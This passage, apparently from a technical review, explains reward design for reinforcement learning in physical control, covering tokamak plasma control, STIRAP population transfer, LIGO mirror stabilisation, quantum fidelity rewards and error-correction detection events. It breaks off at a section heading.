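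The same thresholds would not work for a much larger system. Duncan, Poggi and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Quantum Systems*, note that overall fidelity often falls exponentially with the number of particles. If each of 100 independent particles has a fidelity of 0.99, the overall fidelity is about 0.37. To reach a first threshold of 0.9, each particle would need a fidelity of about 0.999, so the easiest task in the curriculum would already be extremely hard. A designer could start with a lower threshold, but with every particle at 0.9 the overall fidelity is about 0.00003, which is very hard to measure on a real device.

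### Splitting up a tokamak discharge

The tokamak task that stalled at a reward of about 80 out of 100 shows why long episodes slow training. To practise diverting the plasma, the policy first had to stretch and move it, and then try the right actions at the right time. Tracey and colleagues report that a simulated step typically took about two seconds, so an episode of 10,000 steps took more than five hours. Adding more copies of the simulator brought diminishing returns.

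They divided the discharge into chunks and assigned a group of simulators to each one. Episodes in the later chunks started with the plasma already in a suitable state, so from the beginning of training the policy could practise diverting it. Another group of simulators ran the whole discharge. With three chunks, the reward reached 96 in about 10 hours, compared with 40 hours without splitting. These figures are averages over three training runs.

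A chunk could start in a different state from the one in which the previous chunk ended, because Tracey and colleagues calculated each starting state from the desired plasma shape and left out some of the currents that would be present in a real discharge. A policy trained only on chunks might learn to push the coil currents towards their limits, because the next chunk would reset them. It learns to avoid this from the full-length episodes. The team saw no jumps between chunks in simulation or in a test discharge on TCV.

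### The cost of a compulsory sub-goal

Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies, $\Pi_g$ the set of policies that pass through sub-goal $g$, and $J(\pi)$ the designer's measure of policy $\pi$. Every policy in $\Pi_g$ is also in $\Pi$, so

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_g}J(\pi)\ \le\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi}J(\pi)$$

The two sides are equal only if at least one of the best policies passes through the sub-goal. Otherwise, more training cannot close the gap, because training only searches within $\Pi_g$. *Policy-contingent abstraction for robust robot control* (2012) likewise notes that most methods that break a task into a hierarchy cannot guarantee the best overall solution, because they search a smaller set of policies.

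Even when visiting a sub-goal is optional, a bonus for reaching it can lead the policy to take a worse route. If the best route earns a reward of 100 and the best route through the sub-goal earns 90, a plain bonus of more than 10 makes the worse route score higher. Potential-based bonuses avoid this under the conditions described earlier.

Training a separate policy for each stage can further worsen the overall result, even if the sub-goals are sensible. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* describes a method that solves each sub-task without considering the larger policy that will use it. This makes the sub-tasks easier to solve and reuse. But a policy trained to leave a room as quickly as possible will take the nearest door, even if another door is much closer to the final destination.

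*Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the policy for every stage is perfect but the overall result is poor. A learner can reach either of a room's two exits with certainty in half an episode, or take a two-step shortcut that leads to one of them at random. Since both exits are equally good, the best policy takes the shortcut and has almost the whole episode left to collect reward. A hierarchical learner has to choose an exit first, and a policy trained to reach that exit reliably will take the slow route. The learner therefore loses about half of the possible reward, and the amount lost grows with the length of the episode.

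### A quantum transfer that avoids the obvious sub-goal

Suppose an atom has three energy levels and a physicist wants to move it from level 1 to level 3. No available pulse connects these levels directly, but a *pump* pulse connects levels 1 and 2, and a *Stokes* pulse connects levels 2 and 3. The obvious sub-goal is to move the atom to level 2 first. *Optimal quantum control in nanostructures* describes this method, which applies the pump pulse and then the Stokes pulse. It works best when the area of each pulse, its strength added up over time, is an odd multiple of $\pi$.

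The method loses atoms if level 2 is unstable. With constant pulses of length $\tau$ and area $\pi$, the share of atoms in level 2 rises during the pump pulse as $\sin^2(\pi t/2\tau)$, which averages one half. It falls in the same way during the Stokes pulse. An atom therefore spends a total time of about $\tau$ in level 2. If level 2 decays at a rate $\Gamma$ to states outside the system, the fraction lost is approximately

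$$1-e^{-\Gamma \tau}$$

For $\Gamma \tau=0.2$, the loss is about 18%. Stronger, shorter pulses would reduce it, but the equipment limits how strong they can be. At a given pulse strength, better reward weights cannot recover the lost atoms if the policy has to fill level 2 first.

Physicists can avoid most of the loss by starting with the Stokes pulse. This method is called STIRAP, short for stimulated Raman adiabatic passage. It relies on a combination of levels 1 and 3 known as the *dark state*:

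$$|D\rangle=\cos\theta\,|1\rangle-\sin\theta\,|3\rangle,\qquad \tan\theta=\frac{\Omega_P}{\Omega_S}$$

Here $\Omega_P$ and $\Omega_S$ are the strengths of the pump and Stokes pulses. The dark state does not include level 2. When only the Stokes pulse is on, $\theta$ is zero and the dark state is level 1, where the atom starts. The physicist then gradually turns the pump pulse up and the Stokes pulse down, which raises $\theta$ to 90 degrees and changes the dark state to level 3. If the change is slow enough, the atom stays in the dark state throughout and hardly ever enters level 2.

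*Stimulated Raman adiabatic passage analogs in classical physics* (2008) explains that physicists call this order counterintuitive because the Stokes pulse does not act on the level where the atom starts. The transfer is slow enough only if both pulses have areas much greater than 1. By a rough calculation, a smooth transfer loses 1 to 2% of the atoms if it takes 20 times as long as one of the earlier pulses, at the same peak strength. This is ten times as long as the obvious method takes, but it loses about a tenth as many atoms.

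Rewarding progress towards level 2 would steer a learner away from this solution. Even a reward for the share of atoms in level 3 does not at first show that the Stokes pulse is useful, because every atom is still in level 1.

Filling level 2 is sometimes the right choice. *Optimal shape of STIRAP pulses for large dissipation at the intermediate level* (2021) reviews earlier work showing that the obvious order is best when there is no decay and the aim is to minimise the time or the pulse energy. When researchers added a penalty for using an unstable middle level, their optimisation programs produced the counterintuitive order instead. A sub-goal that is right for one device can therefore be wrong for another with the same three levels.

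Porotti, Tamascelli and colleagues (2019), in *Coherent Transport of Quantum States by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a similar problem, in which a policy moves an electron along three quantum dots (tiny regions that can each hold an electron). Most of their simulations used the reward

$$r_t=\alpha\,(-1+\rho_{33}-\rho_{22})-e^{\beta\rho_{22}}$$

where $\rho_{22}$ and $\rho_{33}$ are the probabilities that the electron is in the second and third dots, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The policy discovered the counterintuitive order and moved the electron much faster than the standard pulses. However, the reward already penalised use of the middle dot, so the designers had supplied the most important hint. With five dots, they rewarded only the probability of being in the last one. The policy then completed the transfer in about a third of the time of the known pulse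 sequence. This five-dot simulation had no losses, so it did not test whether the policy could learn by itself to avoid an unstable state.

Brown, Sgroi and colleagues tested this more directly in *Reinforcement learning-enhanced protocols for coherent population-transfer in three-level quantum systems* (2021). Their simulated middle level decayed, and the only reward was the share of the population in the target level at the end, so using the middle level reduced the reward without an added penalty. Both pulses stayed on at constant strength, and the policy adjusted their *detunings*, the differences between their frequencies and those that match the energy levels exactly.

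The policy moved 99.93% of the population to the target, with at most 8.8% in the middle level at any time. The team then used this result to narrow the range of detunings, and also doubled the transfer time. The new policy moved 99.99%, with at most 1.8% in the middle. Its solution differed from both STIRAP and the other standard method, which relies on large detunings throughout. A simpler optimisation with smooth curves reached 99.80% and 99.91% in the two examples the team shows, so reinforcement learning was not the only way to find a good solution.

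These results show that a learner can find a good route without a human-chosen sub-goal, at least when the system is small enough that the final score is informative early in training, as with An and Zhou's two qubits.

### Why good sub-goals are harder to choose in larger systems

A longer task needs more sub-goals, which gives designers more chances to choose badly. If an expert has a 90% chance of placing each sub-goal on a good route, and the choices are independent, the chance of getting ten right is about 35%. Splitting the task keeps the learner's search from growing exponentially with the task's length, but the designer's chance of getting every sub-goal right falls exponentially as sub-goals are added.

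The order of the stages matters too. Five stages can be arranged in 120 orders, and ten in about 3.6 million. Physics usually rules out most of these; for example, a controller cannot stretch a plasma before it forms. But STIRAP shows that the order that seems natural to an expert may be wrong.

People also find it hard to name useful states in systems they cannot picture. In the four rooms, half of Okudo and Yamada's participants placed a sub-goal in a hallway. The companion study's researchers suspect that people would not know where to put one in a single open room. Ahuja and colleagues chose language because it can describe most of the goals that matter to people, but their frozen low-level policy could follow only the kinds of instructions that people had given. Ordinary language has no words for most combinations of the $10^{15}$ amplitudes of a 50-qubit processor. Designers instead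 use summaries such as fidelity, which may give little guidance on what to do next.

Like a reward formula, a sub-goal leaves out most of a large system's state, so a controller can reach the sub-goal in a state from which the next stage fails. For example, the next stage's policy may work from one plasma of the right shape but fail from another whose coils are already close to their current limits. Each additional stage adds another transition where this can happen. If a controller gets through each of ten stages 95% of the time, it completes the whole task only about 60% of the time. Tracey and colleagues suggest starting each stage from a wider range of states so that the stages overlap more. However, starting states can vary in more ways in a larger system, so the policy needs more training to cover them.

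In the method of Wang and colleagues, the number of values to choose depends on the number of sub-goals and how the designer describes them, not on the size of the state space, so a simple description can keep the problem manageable. Their program searches for good values automatically, but it has to train a learner to test each candidate. It also cannot find a useful sub-goal that the description leaves out.

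### Guiding the training or binding the controller

A sub-goal is less risky if it affects only the training. The table shows what remains of each method in the finished controller.

| Method | Effect on the finished controller |
|---|---|
| Potential-based bonus | Leaves the best policy unchanged, under the conditions described earlier |
| Plain bonus | Can make a worse policy score best |
| Rising fidelity thresholds | The controller has to meet only the final threshold |
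| Episodes started part-way | The controller need not pass through the artificial starting states |
| Separate policies that must each finish their stage | The controller still has to complete every stage it starts |

In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) measured how many extra steps controllers took in a small grid world when they had to complete each sub-task before choosing another. The table compares their average number of steps to the goal with that of controllers that could choose again at every step.

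| Trained to | Must finish each sub-task when used | Can choose again at every step when used |
|---|---|---|
| Finish each sub-task | 12 | 11 |
| Choose again at every step | 14 | 8 |

After training, removing the requirement to finish every sub-task saved only one step, because the policy had learned to choose sub-tasks it would have to finish. Training a policy for free choice saved three more steps. That policy did worst when it had to finish every sub-task, so designers need to train a policy for the way they will use it.

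Committing to a sub-task is still useful for exploration, because it takes the learner to places it would rarely reach by choosing a new sub-task at every step. Liu and Jing therefore recommend committing to sub-tasks while gathering experience, but optimising and using a policy that is free to choose again at every step. They prove that with only two levels, if the high-level policy is the best one for committed use, letting it choose again at every step never makes it worse. With more levels, it can make the policy worse, because the lower-level policies may be optimised for different rewards from the ones above them.

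Even a controller that chooses freely among sub-tasks can only combine the ones it has. Sub-goals that only guide training can also have a lasting effect, because the learner may settle near the route they led it to. A designer can test for this by removing the sub-goals and continuing to train. If the designer's measure improves more than it does when the sub-goals are kept for the same amount of extra training, the sub-goals were probably limiting the policy. If it does not, a better route may still exist. Training some policies from scratch without the sub-goals is a stronger test, where the task is easy enough to allow it.

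## Rewards read directly from physical measurements

Designers need to know less about how to reach a good solution if the reward is a quantity scientists already use to judge the apparatus, such as the noise in a detector or the fidelity of a quantum state. However, experts usually still have to convert this quantity into a signal that a learner can use, because it may be available only at the end of an experiment, or the part that matters may be a tiny fraction of the total.

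### Noise in a band of frequencies

LIGO detects gravitational waves by measuring changes in the distance between mirrors four kilometres apart. Even the loudest waves have the same effect as moving a mirror by about $10^{-19}$ metres. Tides and ground vibration cause disturbances about $10^{13}$ times larger, so control systems constantly correct the mirrors. These corrections also shake the mirrors slightly, which limits the detector's sensitivity between 10 and 30 hertz. Less noise in this band would help astronomers study heavier black holes and could double the warning time before two neutron stars collide.

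Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, trained a controller for the mirror angle that is hardest to stabilise. The sensors measure this angle well below a few hertz. Between 10 and 30 hertz, their own noise is orders of magnitude larger than the signal from the mirrors, and a controller that reacts to the noise tilts the mirrors for no reason. If the laser hits a mirror at a distance $y$ from its axis of rotation, a tilt $\theta$ changes the measured length by

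$$\Delta L=y\,\theta$$

With the laser 1 millimetre off-centre, a tilt of $10^{-16}$ radians has about the same effect as one of the loudest gravitational waves.

A weaker controller would not solve the problem. The ground keeps tilting the mirrors, mostly below 3 hertz, and the pressure of the laser light makes this motion unstable. The controller therefore has to act strongly on slow motion while adding almost no fast motion.

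A reward for keeping the total angular error small would not capture this requirement. Suppose a mirror sways slowly by 10 units and also trembles by 0.1 units in the frequency band that matters. The combined (root-mean-square) error is 10.0005 units, so eliminating the tremor would reduce it by only 0.005%. A learner would get more reward by slightly reducing the slow sway, even if that made the tremor several times worse.

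Buchli and colleagues built their reward from filters instead, and call the method Deep Loop Shaping. A filter keeps only the part of a signal that varies within a chosen range of frequencies. It combines recent values, so it gives a result at every step. The program converts the size of each filter's output to a score between 0 and 1, using an S-shaped curve like those in the tokamak rewards. The score is 0.95 at a level the designers call *good* and 0.05 at a level they call *bad*. The table shows the settings for their best controller, in the arbitrary units ("counts") of LIGO's control system.

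| Signal | Frequencies | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in mirror angle | Below 3 Hz | 20 | 300 |
| Control action | 8 to 20 Hz | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Control action | 20 to 30 Hz | 0.01 | 1 |
| Control action | 30 to 130 Hz | 0.5 | 100 |

The reward at each step is the product of the four scores. If all four signals are at their good levels, the reward is about 0.81. If one is at its bad level and the others stay good, the reward drops to 0.04.

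Three of the scores depend on what the controller does, although the designers ultimately care about how the mirrors move. They could not score the mirrors' motion between 10 and 30 hertz because sensor noise hides it. The control action is a reliable proxy for that motion, but the designers had reason to trust it only because they knew that the suspension passes on less and less of the controller's force as the frequency rises, and that nearly all the unwanted motion in this band comes from the controller.

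Because the filters' output depends on earlier values of the signal, the reward does too. The policy needs some of this history to predict its reward, so it receives the last 256 observations, which cover one second. Buchli and colleagues found the necessary length by experiment. They trained the policy in a simulator based on measurements of the real detector, and randomly varied the seismic noise and the frequency of the unstable motion.

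### The test at LIGO

On 5 December 2024, the policy controlled the mirror angle at the observatory in Livingston, Louisiana, for more than ten minutes. The table compares the policy with the observatory's standard controller, which engineers had improved by hand for over a decade.

| Controller | Error in mirror angle (counts) | Control action, 10 to 30 Hz (counts) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.3 | 0.79 |
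| Learned | 33 | 0.025 |

The learned policy reduced control noise in the band by a factor of more than 30, and by up to 100 in parts of it. This brought the noise below the designers' target of one tenth of the *quantum back-action limit*, which is the noise caused by random variation in the light's pressure. The improvement applies to one of many control loops, so LIGO's sensitivity will improve much less than this until engineers also reduce the other sources of noise.

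The new controller's overall error in the mirror angle was almost three times as large as the old one's. By the team's reported sensor calibration, this is about 80 billionths of a radian, well within the limit of 250 billionths. A reward based only on small angular error would have ranked the new controller below the old one.

An earlier policy ran for almost an hour in August 2024 and reduced control noise in the band by a factor of about four. Its reward scored the angular error at all frequencies. For the December policy, Buchli and colleagues scored only slow errors and relaxed the good and bad levels tenfold, but they also changed the network and doubled the length of its history. The new reward alone may not explain the improvement from a factor of four to more than 30.

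The team also designed linear controllers by *convex optimisation*, a conventional method that reliably finds the best solution when the problem has a suitable mathematical form. The goal was similar: minimising a weighted combination of angular error and control action in the observation band. In simulation, these controllers achieved similar noise levels to the learned policies, although those using a comparable length of history did not match the December policy. Much of the benefit may therefore come from defining the goal in the right frequency bands, regardless of the method used to optimise it.

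Buchli and colleagues still considered the linear controllers unfit for use on the real detector because they were unstable without feedback from the mirrors and reacted violently to a simulated disturbance near the frequency of the unstable motion. The learned policy, whose design limits the size of its output, reacted gently. The comparison was uneven, since the linear controllers had help from a second, stabilising controller but also had to meet a stricter robustness condition than necessary.

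Above about 5 hertz, the learned policy's output was less steady over time than the standard controller's, a flaw that its reward did not measure. LIGO's search for colliding black holes and neutron stars works best when the background noise has constant statistical properties, because brief changes in the noise can cause false alarms. The effect was weak, and Buchli and colleagues conclude that the large reduction in noise is still a clear benefit. They warn that the unsteadiness could matter in a more sensitive detector and want future policies to reduce it.

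They had already added the score for 30 to 130 hertz because, without it, policies did very well in the observation band but sometimes produced extra noise above that band.

### The knowledge behind the filters

The LIGO reward has eight score levels and fourteen filter frequencies, about as many hand-set numbers as the reward for the EAST tokamak. But physics determines much of what the LIGO numbers have to achieve. The quantum limit sets a target for the noise, and the geometry of the laser beam sets one for the angular error. The designers still had to choose filters sharp enough to separate the weak signal in the observation band from the much stronger one below it.

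This work grows with the number of things to control, and the detector has hundreds of moving parts and optical settings to stabilise. If each control loop needed its own set of filters, the number of filter settings would grow in proportion to the number of loops, far more slowly than the state space can. Loops that affect one another need more thought.

Buchli and colleagues tested such a case on a three-mirror device at a 40-metre prototype detector at Caltech. They scored noise in sensor coordinates, where it affects the measurement, and total error in mirror coordinates, because the mirrors have to stay within a safe range. The policy reduced each quantity in the coordinates used to score it, but not on every channel in the other coordinates. With several linked outputs, a designer therefore has to decide what to measure and which coordinates to measure it in, and both choices require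 an understanding of the device.

### Pressure below a predicted limit

A fusion reactor needs high plasma pressure, but raising the pressure can trigger a *tearing instability*, which breaks the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma. By the time sensors detect the instability, the plasma may have lost energy it can't recover, and it often disrupts soon afterwards. A reward for pressure alone would encourage the controller to raise the pressure despite this risk. A penalty for each disruption would come only after the controller had made the mistake, and detailed physical calculations of the risk are too slow to use during a discharge.

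Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used a learned model to predict the plasma's pressure and its *tearability*, the likelihood of a tearing instability, 25 milliseconds ahead. With $\beta_N$ as the predicted pressure on a standard scale, $T$ as the tearability and $k$ as a threshold, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}\beta_N & \text{if } T<k\\ k-T & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

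Suppose the pressure is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. The reward is 2 at a tearability of 0.49, −0.01 at 0.51, and −0.4 at 0.9. The large drop at the threshold makes safety more important than pressure, and the continued decline beyond it guides the policy back towards safety.

The formula implicitly weighs pressure against risk. In a single-step calculation, trying to raise the pressure from 2 to 2.1 is worthwhile if the chance of crossing the threshold is below about 5%. This figure depends on the pressure scale, which physicists did not choose to set this trade-off.

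The policy controlled the total power of the heating beams and one aspect of the plasma's shape, its triangularity. Seo and colleagues tested it on the DIII-D tokamak, in conditions like those planned for ITER, with one discharge for each of three thresholds. They compared these three discharges with two under conventional control.

| Controller | Result |
|---|---|
| Conventional, pressure target 2.3 | Instability at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
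| Conventional, pressure target 1.7 | Stable |
| Learned, $k=0.2$ | Large instability at 5.5 s |
| Learned, $k=0.5$ | Stable to the planned end |
| Learned, $k=0.7$ | Stable to the planned end, but at a higher predicted risk |

With the middle threshold, the policy also achieved more pressure over the whole discharge than the stable conventional controller. The plasma's estimated tearability stayed just below 0.5, but the estimate comes from the same kind of model that supplied the reward, so it mainly confirms that the policy did what its training encouraged. The plasma's survival is independent evidence, but only from a single discharge.

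The most cautious threshold gave the worst result of the three. The model predicted the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the policy tried to reduce the heating. But the beams had already reached the minimum power operators had set to keep the plasma in a high-performance state, a limit not included in training. A lower threshold made the policy reduce the power more often, so it reached the limit more often. To choose $k$, the designers therefore had to decide how much risk to accept and know how the policy would interact with rules elsewhere in the machine.

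The reward formula would stay the same if the model described the plasma in much greater detail, but the formula covers only one kind of instability. To avoid others, a designer needs a predictor and a threshold for each, and enough past data to train the predictors. If a model fails to predict a danger, the reward is the same as if the danger were absent.

### Several predictions on one machine

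Researchers at Princeton have since built PACMAN, a common system for such predictions on DIII-D. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes the system and five experiments with it. PACMAN collects measurements, runs learned models, passes their predictions to controllers, and turns the controllers' decisions into commands for the machine. The whole cycle typically takes about 20 milliseconds, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026).

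In one experiment, a policy trained by reinforcement learning took complete control of the heating systems. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) reports that the other four experiments predicted bursts of energy from the plasma's edge, adjusted density and rotation, controlled waves driven by fast particles, and prevented a tearing instability. A model predicted that instability about 200 milliseconds in advance, and a *state machine*, a set of rules for switching between modes of operation, acted on the prediction. A good prediction can therefore be useful without any reward if engineers already know how to respond to it.

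PACMAN reduces the work of adding a new prediction. Installing the first model took months, but the second took a couple of days. Models run independently, and a model skips any step where it lacks an essential measurement. People still set the goals and the upper and lower limits on the controllers' commands. These limits protect the machine, but the failed discharge of Seo and colleagues shows why training should include them.

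Predictions have also improved. *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, 2026) describes a model that reliably predicts tearing instabilities more than 500 milliseconds before they start. The longer warning leaves time for slower adjustments. For example, turning the mirrors that aim the microwave heating takes about 100 milliseconds to affect the plasma.

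### The fidelity of the final state

For a final state $\psi$ and a target state $\psi_*$, Duncan and colleagues write fidelity, the most common measure of success in quantum control, as

$$F=|\langle\psi_*|\psi\rangle|^2$$

The bracket measures how much the two states overlap. The formula has no weights to tune and applies to any number of qubits, but designers often rescale it because the last improvements raise plain fidelity only slightly.

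An and Zhou's reward, $-\log_{10}(1-F)$, measures the remaining error on a logarithmic scale. Improving fidelity from 0.9 to 0.91 and from 0.99 to 0.999 are almost equal gains in plain fidelity (0.01 and 0.009), but the logarithmic reward rises by 0.046 in the first case and by 1 in the second. The logarithmic reward is closer to what the designer of a quantum computer wants. If errors are independent, a calculation of 1,000 operations runs without error about 37% of the time when each operation has a fidelity of 0.999, but only about 0.004% of the time at 0.99.

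The logarithm helps only near the target. For a ten-qubit system with a fidelity of 0.001, doubling the fidelity raises the logarithmic reward by 0.0004. The logarithm can also change which policy is best when results vary between runs. A policy that always reaches 0.99 gets a reward of 2, while one that reaches 0.99999 half the time and 0.9 the other half gets 3 on average, although its average error is five times larger. This problem does not arise in simulations without randomness, such as those in An and Zhou's experiments.

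Some designers add further terms. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Auxiliary Task-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Control*, tested the following reward in simulations of one, two and eight qubits:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}10000+1000\,(F_t-F_{t-1}) & \text{if } F_t\ge f_0\\ 100\,F_t+1000\,(F_t-F_{t-1}) & \text{if } F_t<f_0\end{cases}$$

Here $F_t$ is the fidelity at step $t$ and $f_0$ is the fidelity the designer considers good enough. The reward encourages steady improvement and adds a large bonus for success. Unlike plain fidelity, it needs tuning, since the designer has to choose three constants and a threshold.

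All of these rewards are easy to calculate in a simulator, which tracks the full quantum state. A real device gives only random measurement results, and measuring the state usually disturbs it. To estimate an error of 0.001 to within about 10%, an experimenter needs around 100,000 repetitions, even with a measurement that tests directly for the target state. With fewer repetitions, there may be no failures, which would make the logarithmic reward infinite. Training would take far too long if every candidate policy needed such an estimate.

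### Learning from one yes-or-no measurement

Sivak, Eickbusch and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Quantum Control with Reinforcement Learning*, avoid estimating fidelity during training. At the end of each episode, they make one measurement that tests whether the system is in the target state. The reward $R$ is 1 if the test succeeds and −1 if it fails. In the ideal case, the probability of success equals the fidelity, so the average reward is

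$$\mathbb{E}[R]=F\cdot 1+(1-F)\cdot(-1)=2F-1$$

The policy with the highest average reward therefore also has the highest fidelity, although nobody has to know the fidelity or the quantum state.

A single test is weak evidence of a policy's quality. A policy with a fidelity of 0.9 fails one test in ten, while a policy with a fidelity of 0.5 passes half of its tests, so the worse policy sometimes gets the better reward. Researchers usually test each candidate many times and average the results. Sivak and colleagues instead try a slightly different candidate in every run and update the policy after each batch of 1,000 runs, which largely averages out the randomness. They also keep each update small to limit the effect of an unlucky batch.

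The method was tested in simulation on an oscillator, a device that can hold a varying number of photons. An extra qubit controls the oscillator and provides the measurements. The goal was to prepare a state with each exact photon number from 1 to 10, using a sequence with 85 adjustable parameters. The simulation tracked 100 levels of the oscillator, but the policy had no access to the oscillator's state.

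After four million simulated runs, the policy reached a fidelity above 0.99 for all ten states, and above 0.999 for the one-photon state. With the same number of runs, two standard search methods did less well. Nelder-Mead exceeded 0.99 only for the one- and two-photon states, and simulated annealing only for the one-photon state. Sivak and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that needed ten million measurements to learn an operation with just 16 parameters, because it reconstructed the quantum state. They estimate that four million runs on a real device could take as little as ten minutes, although restarting the instruments would probably add to this.

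The test must be accurate, because training maximises the chance of passing the actual test and any error in it changes what the policy learns. Photon numbers have a simple test, a pulse that flips the extra qubit only if the oscillator holds exactly the right number of photons. Experimenters can calibrate this pulse separately, and the same design works for every photon number. For most other target states, they could not build a direct test they trusted.

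Sivak and colleagues instead test properties of the target. A *grid state*, which is useful for correcting errors, has two properties that together identify it. In each episode, the program tests one of them at random and rewards the policy if the state passes. The average reward no longer has a simple relation to fidelity, but the grid state still scores highest. The test was approximate, and the policy learned to prepare approximate grid states with a sequence of 288 parameters.

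A designer therefore needs to know the target well enough to test for it. It also helps to know roughly how hard the target is to prepare, because the team had to choose the length of the control sequence in advance. Whether the test becomes harder to design in a larger system depends on the target. Some families of states have simple properties at any size, while a general state of many qubits may have none that experimenters can measure reliably.

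Using a single measurement greatly reduces the work per attempt, but it does not make success more common. About one in a batch of 1,000 random ten-qubit states would pass the test, and with 20 qubits, one success would take about 1,000 such batches.

### Information that is still recoverable

Final fidelity can also fail as a reward when the best strategy has to begin with something that looks harmful. In *Reinforcement Learning with Neural Networks for Quantum Feedback*, Fösel, Tighineanu and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to protect the unknown state of one qubit from noise, using a few extra qubits. The obvious reward is the overlap between the qubit's initial and final states.

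To do well, the policy has to spread the information over several qubits, detect and correct errors, and then return the information to one qubit. A partly finished sequence is often worse than doing nothing, for example because it can leave the information in a fragile state that decays faster. If a learner starts from doing nothing, most small changes therefore lower its reward. The team estimates that the chance of choosing a good sequence at random is far below $10^{-12}$. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward worked only for some tasks with very few qubits and operations.

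Fösel and colleagues designed a reward that measures how much of the original information anyone could still recover. They consider two opposite states of the original qubit, such as 0 and 1, and ask how well the best possible measurement could tell them apart after the noise and the policy's actions. As long as the two remain perfectly distinguishable, the difference between them has survived. The qubit could have started in any state, so the reward uses the pair that has become hardest to distinguish:

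$$\mathcal{R}_Q(t)=\frac12\min_{\vec n}\big\|\rho_{\vec n}(t)-\rho_{-\vec n}(t)\big\|_1$$

Here $\vec n$ and $-\vec n$ label a pair of opposite starting states, and $\rho_{\vec n}(t)$ describes the state of all the qubits at time $t$ if the memory started in $\vec n$. The double bars denote the size of the difference between the two descriptions. The result, which Fösel and colleagues call the *recoverable quantum information*, is 1 if every pair remains perfectly distinguishable and 0 if at least one pair has become identical.

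A simple code shows why this is a better guide. Suppose the policy stores 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, and noise flips one of the three qubits. The state 000 might become 100, while 111 becomes 011. A majority vote can tell them apart, so the information survives even though nobody has corrected the error. If each qubit flips with 10% probability, the formula gives 0.944 for the code and 0.8 for a single unprotected qubit. The policy can be rewarded for this improvement as soon as it has spread the information across the qubits, before it has learned to detect errors or reverse the encoding.

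With four qubits, the policy first learned to avoid measurements that destroy the information. It then learned a version of this three-qubit code and used the fourth qubit to check for errors. When a check gave an unexpected result, the policy made further measurements to find the faulty qubit. These adaptive checks preserved the information about 15% longer than a fixed schedule did.

The same reward also worked when Fösel and colleagues changed which qubits could interact or which ones the policy could measure. In other tests, a fluctuating field disturbed all the qubits together, and the policy learned to use neighbouring qubits as sensors for the field. The designers only had to describe each device's noise and available operations, without supplying new sub-goals.

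The policy did need extra rewards to return the information to a single qubit, because recoverable information can stay high while the information remains spread across several qubits. Near the end of each sequence, these rewards favoured overlap with the original state and penalised the policy if several qubits still held the information. They are hand-written guidance, but apply only to the last part of the task.

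The reward also had to cover every possible starting state. A policy trained on one known state could have let the qubit decay and then prepared that state again, scoring perfectly without preserving anything. Fösel and colleagues prevented this by simulating the effect of each sequence on all starting states at once, which requires tracking only four combinations of states.

A single measurement on a real device cannot reveal the recoverable information, so the team calculated it in simulation. They first trained a policy that could see the full simulated state, then trained a second network to imitate it using only measurement results. The second network could run on real hardware.

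Adding qubits makes the reward harder to calculate, though not harder to define. A full description of a noisy system of $n$ qubits takes $4^n$ numbers, which is 256 for four qubits, about a million for ten and about $10^{12}$ for twenty. Fösel and colleagues expected that improvements could extend their method to perhaps ten qubits. For larger machines, they suggested training policies for small modules and linking the modules.

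## Local proxies that keep their signal as the system grows

Fidelity and recoverable quantum information each describe a whole device with one number. Even when such a number matches the designer's goal exactly, it can be a poor reward for a large machine, because the learner has to work out which of thousands of settings changed the score, and failures to learn from become rare as the machine improves. Researchers in quantum error correction have avoided both problems by rewarding many local measurements that tend to improve along with the overall result.

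### Thousands of settings and one score

Suppose a program changes all $N$ settings of a device slightly and at random in every trial, and each change moves the overall score up or down by a similar amount $a$. When the program estimates the effect of one setting, the other $N-1$ changes act as noise. After $B$ trials, the signal-to-noise ratio is roughly

$$\frac{a}{a\sqrt{(N-1)/B}}=\sqrt{\frac{B}{N-1}}$$

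Reaching a ratio of 2 takes about $4N$ trials, or 200 for a device with 50 settings and about 155,000 for one with 38,670. Changing one setting at a time does not avoid this growth, because each setting then needs its own trials.

Sivak, Morvan and colleagues at Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind faced this problem in *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025), where they tuned up to 2,657 settings on Willow, a superconducting quantum processor. The settings include the strengths and frequencies of the pulses that operate the qubits, and the best values for these settings drift over time. Engineers normally stop the computation to recalibrate, which will not be practical for future computations that must run for days or months.

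The team worked mainly with the *surface code*, which spreads one logical qubit over a square grid of data qubits. Measure qubits sit between them, and in every cycle each one checks a joint property of its neighbours without revealing the stored information. If nothing goes wrong, a check gives the same result in consecutive cycles. A change is a *detection event*, and the group of measurements that reveals it is a *detector*. The decoder uses the pattern of these events to choose a correction. The *logical error rate* is the probability per cycle that the stored information is still wrong after this correction.

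The code's *distance*, $d$, is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change the stored information without triggering any detector. A distance-5 surface code uses 49 qubits, and a distance-15 code uses 449.

The designer cares about the logical error rate, but the Google team give three reasons why it does not scale as an objective. First, the rate falls exponentially with distance $d$, so measuring it takes exponentially more cycles. Estimating a rate to within about 10% requires around 100 failures. At one failure in 1,300 cycles, that takes 130,000 cycles, or about a tenth of a second at a microsecond per cycle. At one failure in a trillion cycles, the same estimate would take about three years for a single candidate. Second, the rate is a single value for all the settings, and the number of settings grows roughly as $d^2$. Third, nobody can measure the rate during a real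 computation, because the correct logical state is generally unknown.

Detection events avoid these drawbacks. A detector that fires in 5% of cycles produces about 100 events in 2,000 cycles at any code distance. Detection events also occur during a computation, whatever the logical state, and each can be traced to a small part of the machine. The team therefore rewarded a low average rate of detection events.

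### Why fewer detection events mean fewer logical errors

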